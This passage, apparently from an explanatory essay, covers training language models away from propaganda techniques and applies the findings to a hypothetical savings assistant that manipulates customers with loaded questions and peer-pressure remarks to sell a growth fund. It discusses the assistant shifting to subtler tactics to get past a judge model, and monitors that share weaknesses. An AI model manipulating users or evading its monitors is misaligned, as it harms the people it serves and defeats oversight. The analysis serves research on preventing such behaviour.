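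The largest reduction was in the use of persuasion techniques. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) gave Llama 3.1 pairs of articles making the same point, one propagandistic and one plain, and trained it to prefer the plain one. When asked for propaganda afterwards, it used an average of 1.8 techniques per article, such as loaded language and appeals to fear, down from 24.1. A classifier judged 10% of its articles to be propaganda, down from 77%. GPT-4o, which was only instructed not to write propaganda, still complied with 99% of requests for it.

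The 1.8 figure covers only five techniques, so it can't by itself rule out displacement to other techniques. But two people read 50 of the articles, and one found a single case of propaganda while the other found none, which makes a wholesale switch to other obvious techniques unlikely. The classifier and the readers could both have missed a switch to something subtler, such as leaving out inconvenient facts. Jose and colleagues didn't measure whether the new articles changed fewer minds. Their training had no reward for persuading anyone, so it belongs in the last row of the table above, where a penalty causes little displacement.

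### Retraining the question at step 3

For the savings assistant, this suggests training on pairs of questions. One question in each pair would assume that the customer is behind or needs a growth fund, and the other would ask whether that is true. The assistant would learn to prefer the second kind, so the company wouldn't have to list every tactic it wants to avoid. Fixed pairs also give the assistant less opportunity to search for wording that gets past a judge.

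The operator's instruction to favour the growth fund is a bigger obstacle. If the company keeps that instruction and continues to reward sales, the pressure that produced the loaded question remains. The assistant could then ask a neutral question at step 3 and rely more on the remark about the saver's peers at step 4.

To find out whether this has happened, the company needs a measure that was not used in the training. Cundy and Gleave recommend holding back a separate monitor, but Wong and colleagues found that judges share weaknesses, so a second language model is a doubtful choice. It would be better to ask a random sample of savers, before any money moves, whether they are behind on retirement and how they know. If as many wrongly say yes after the retraining as before, the penalty has changed little besides the assistant's wording.
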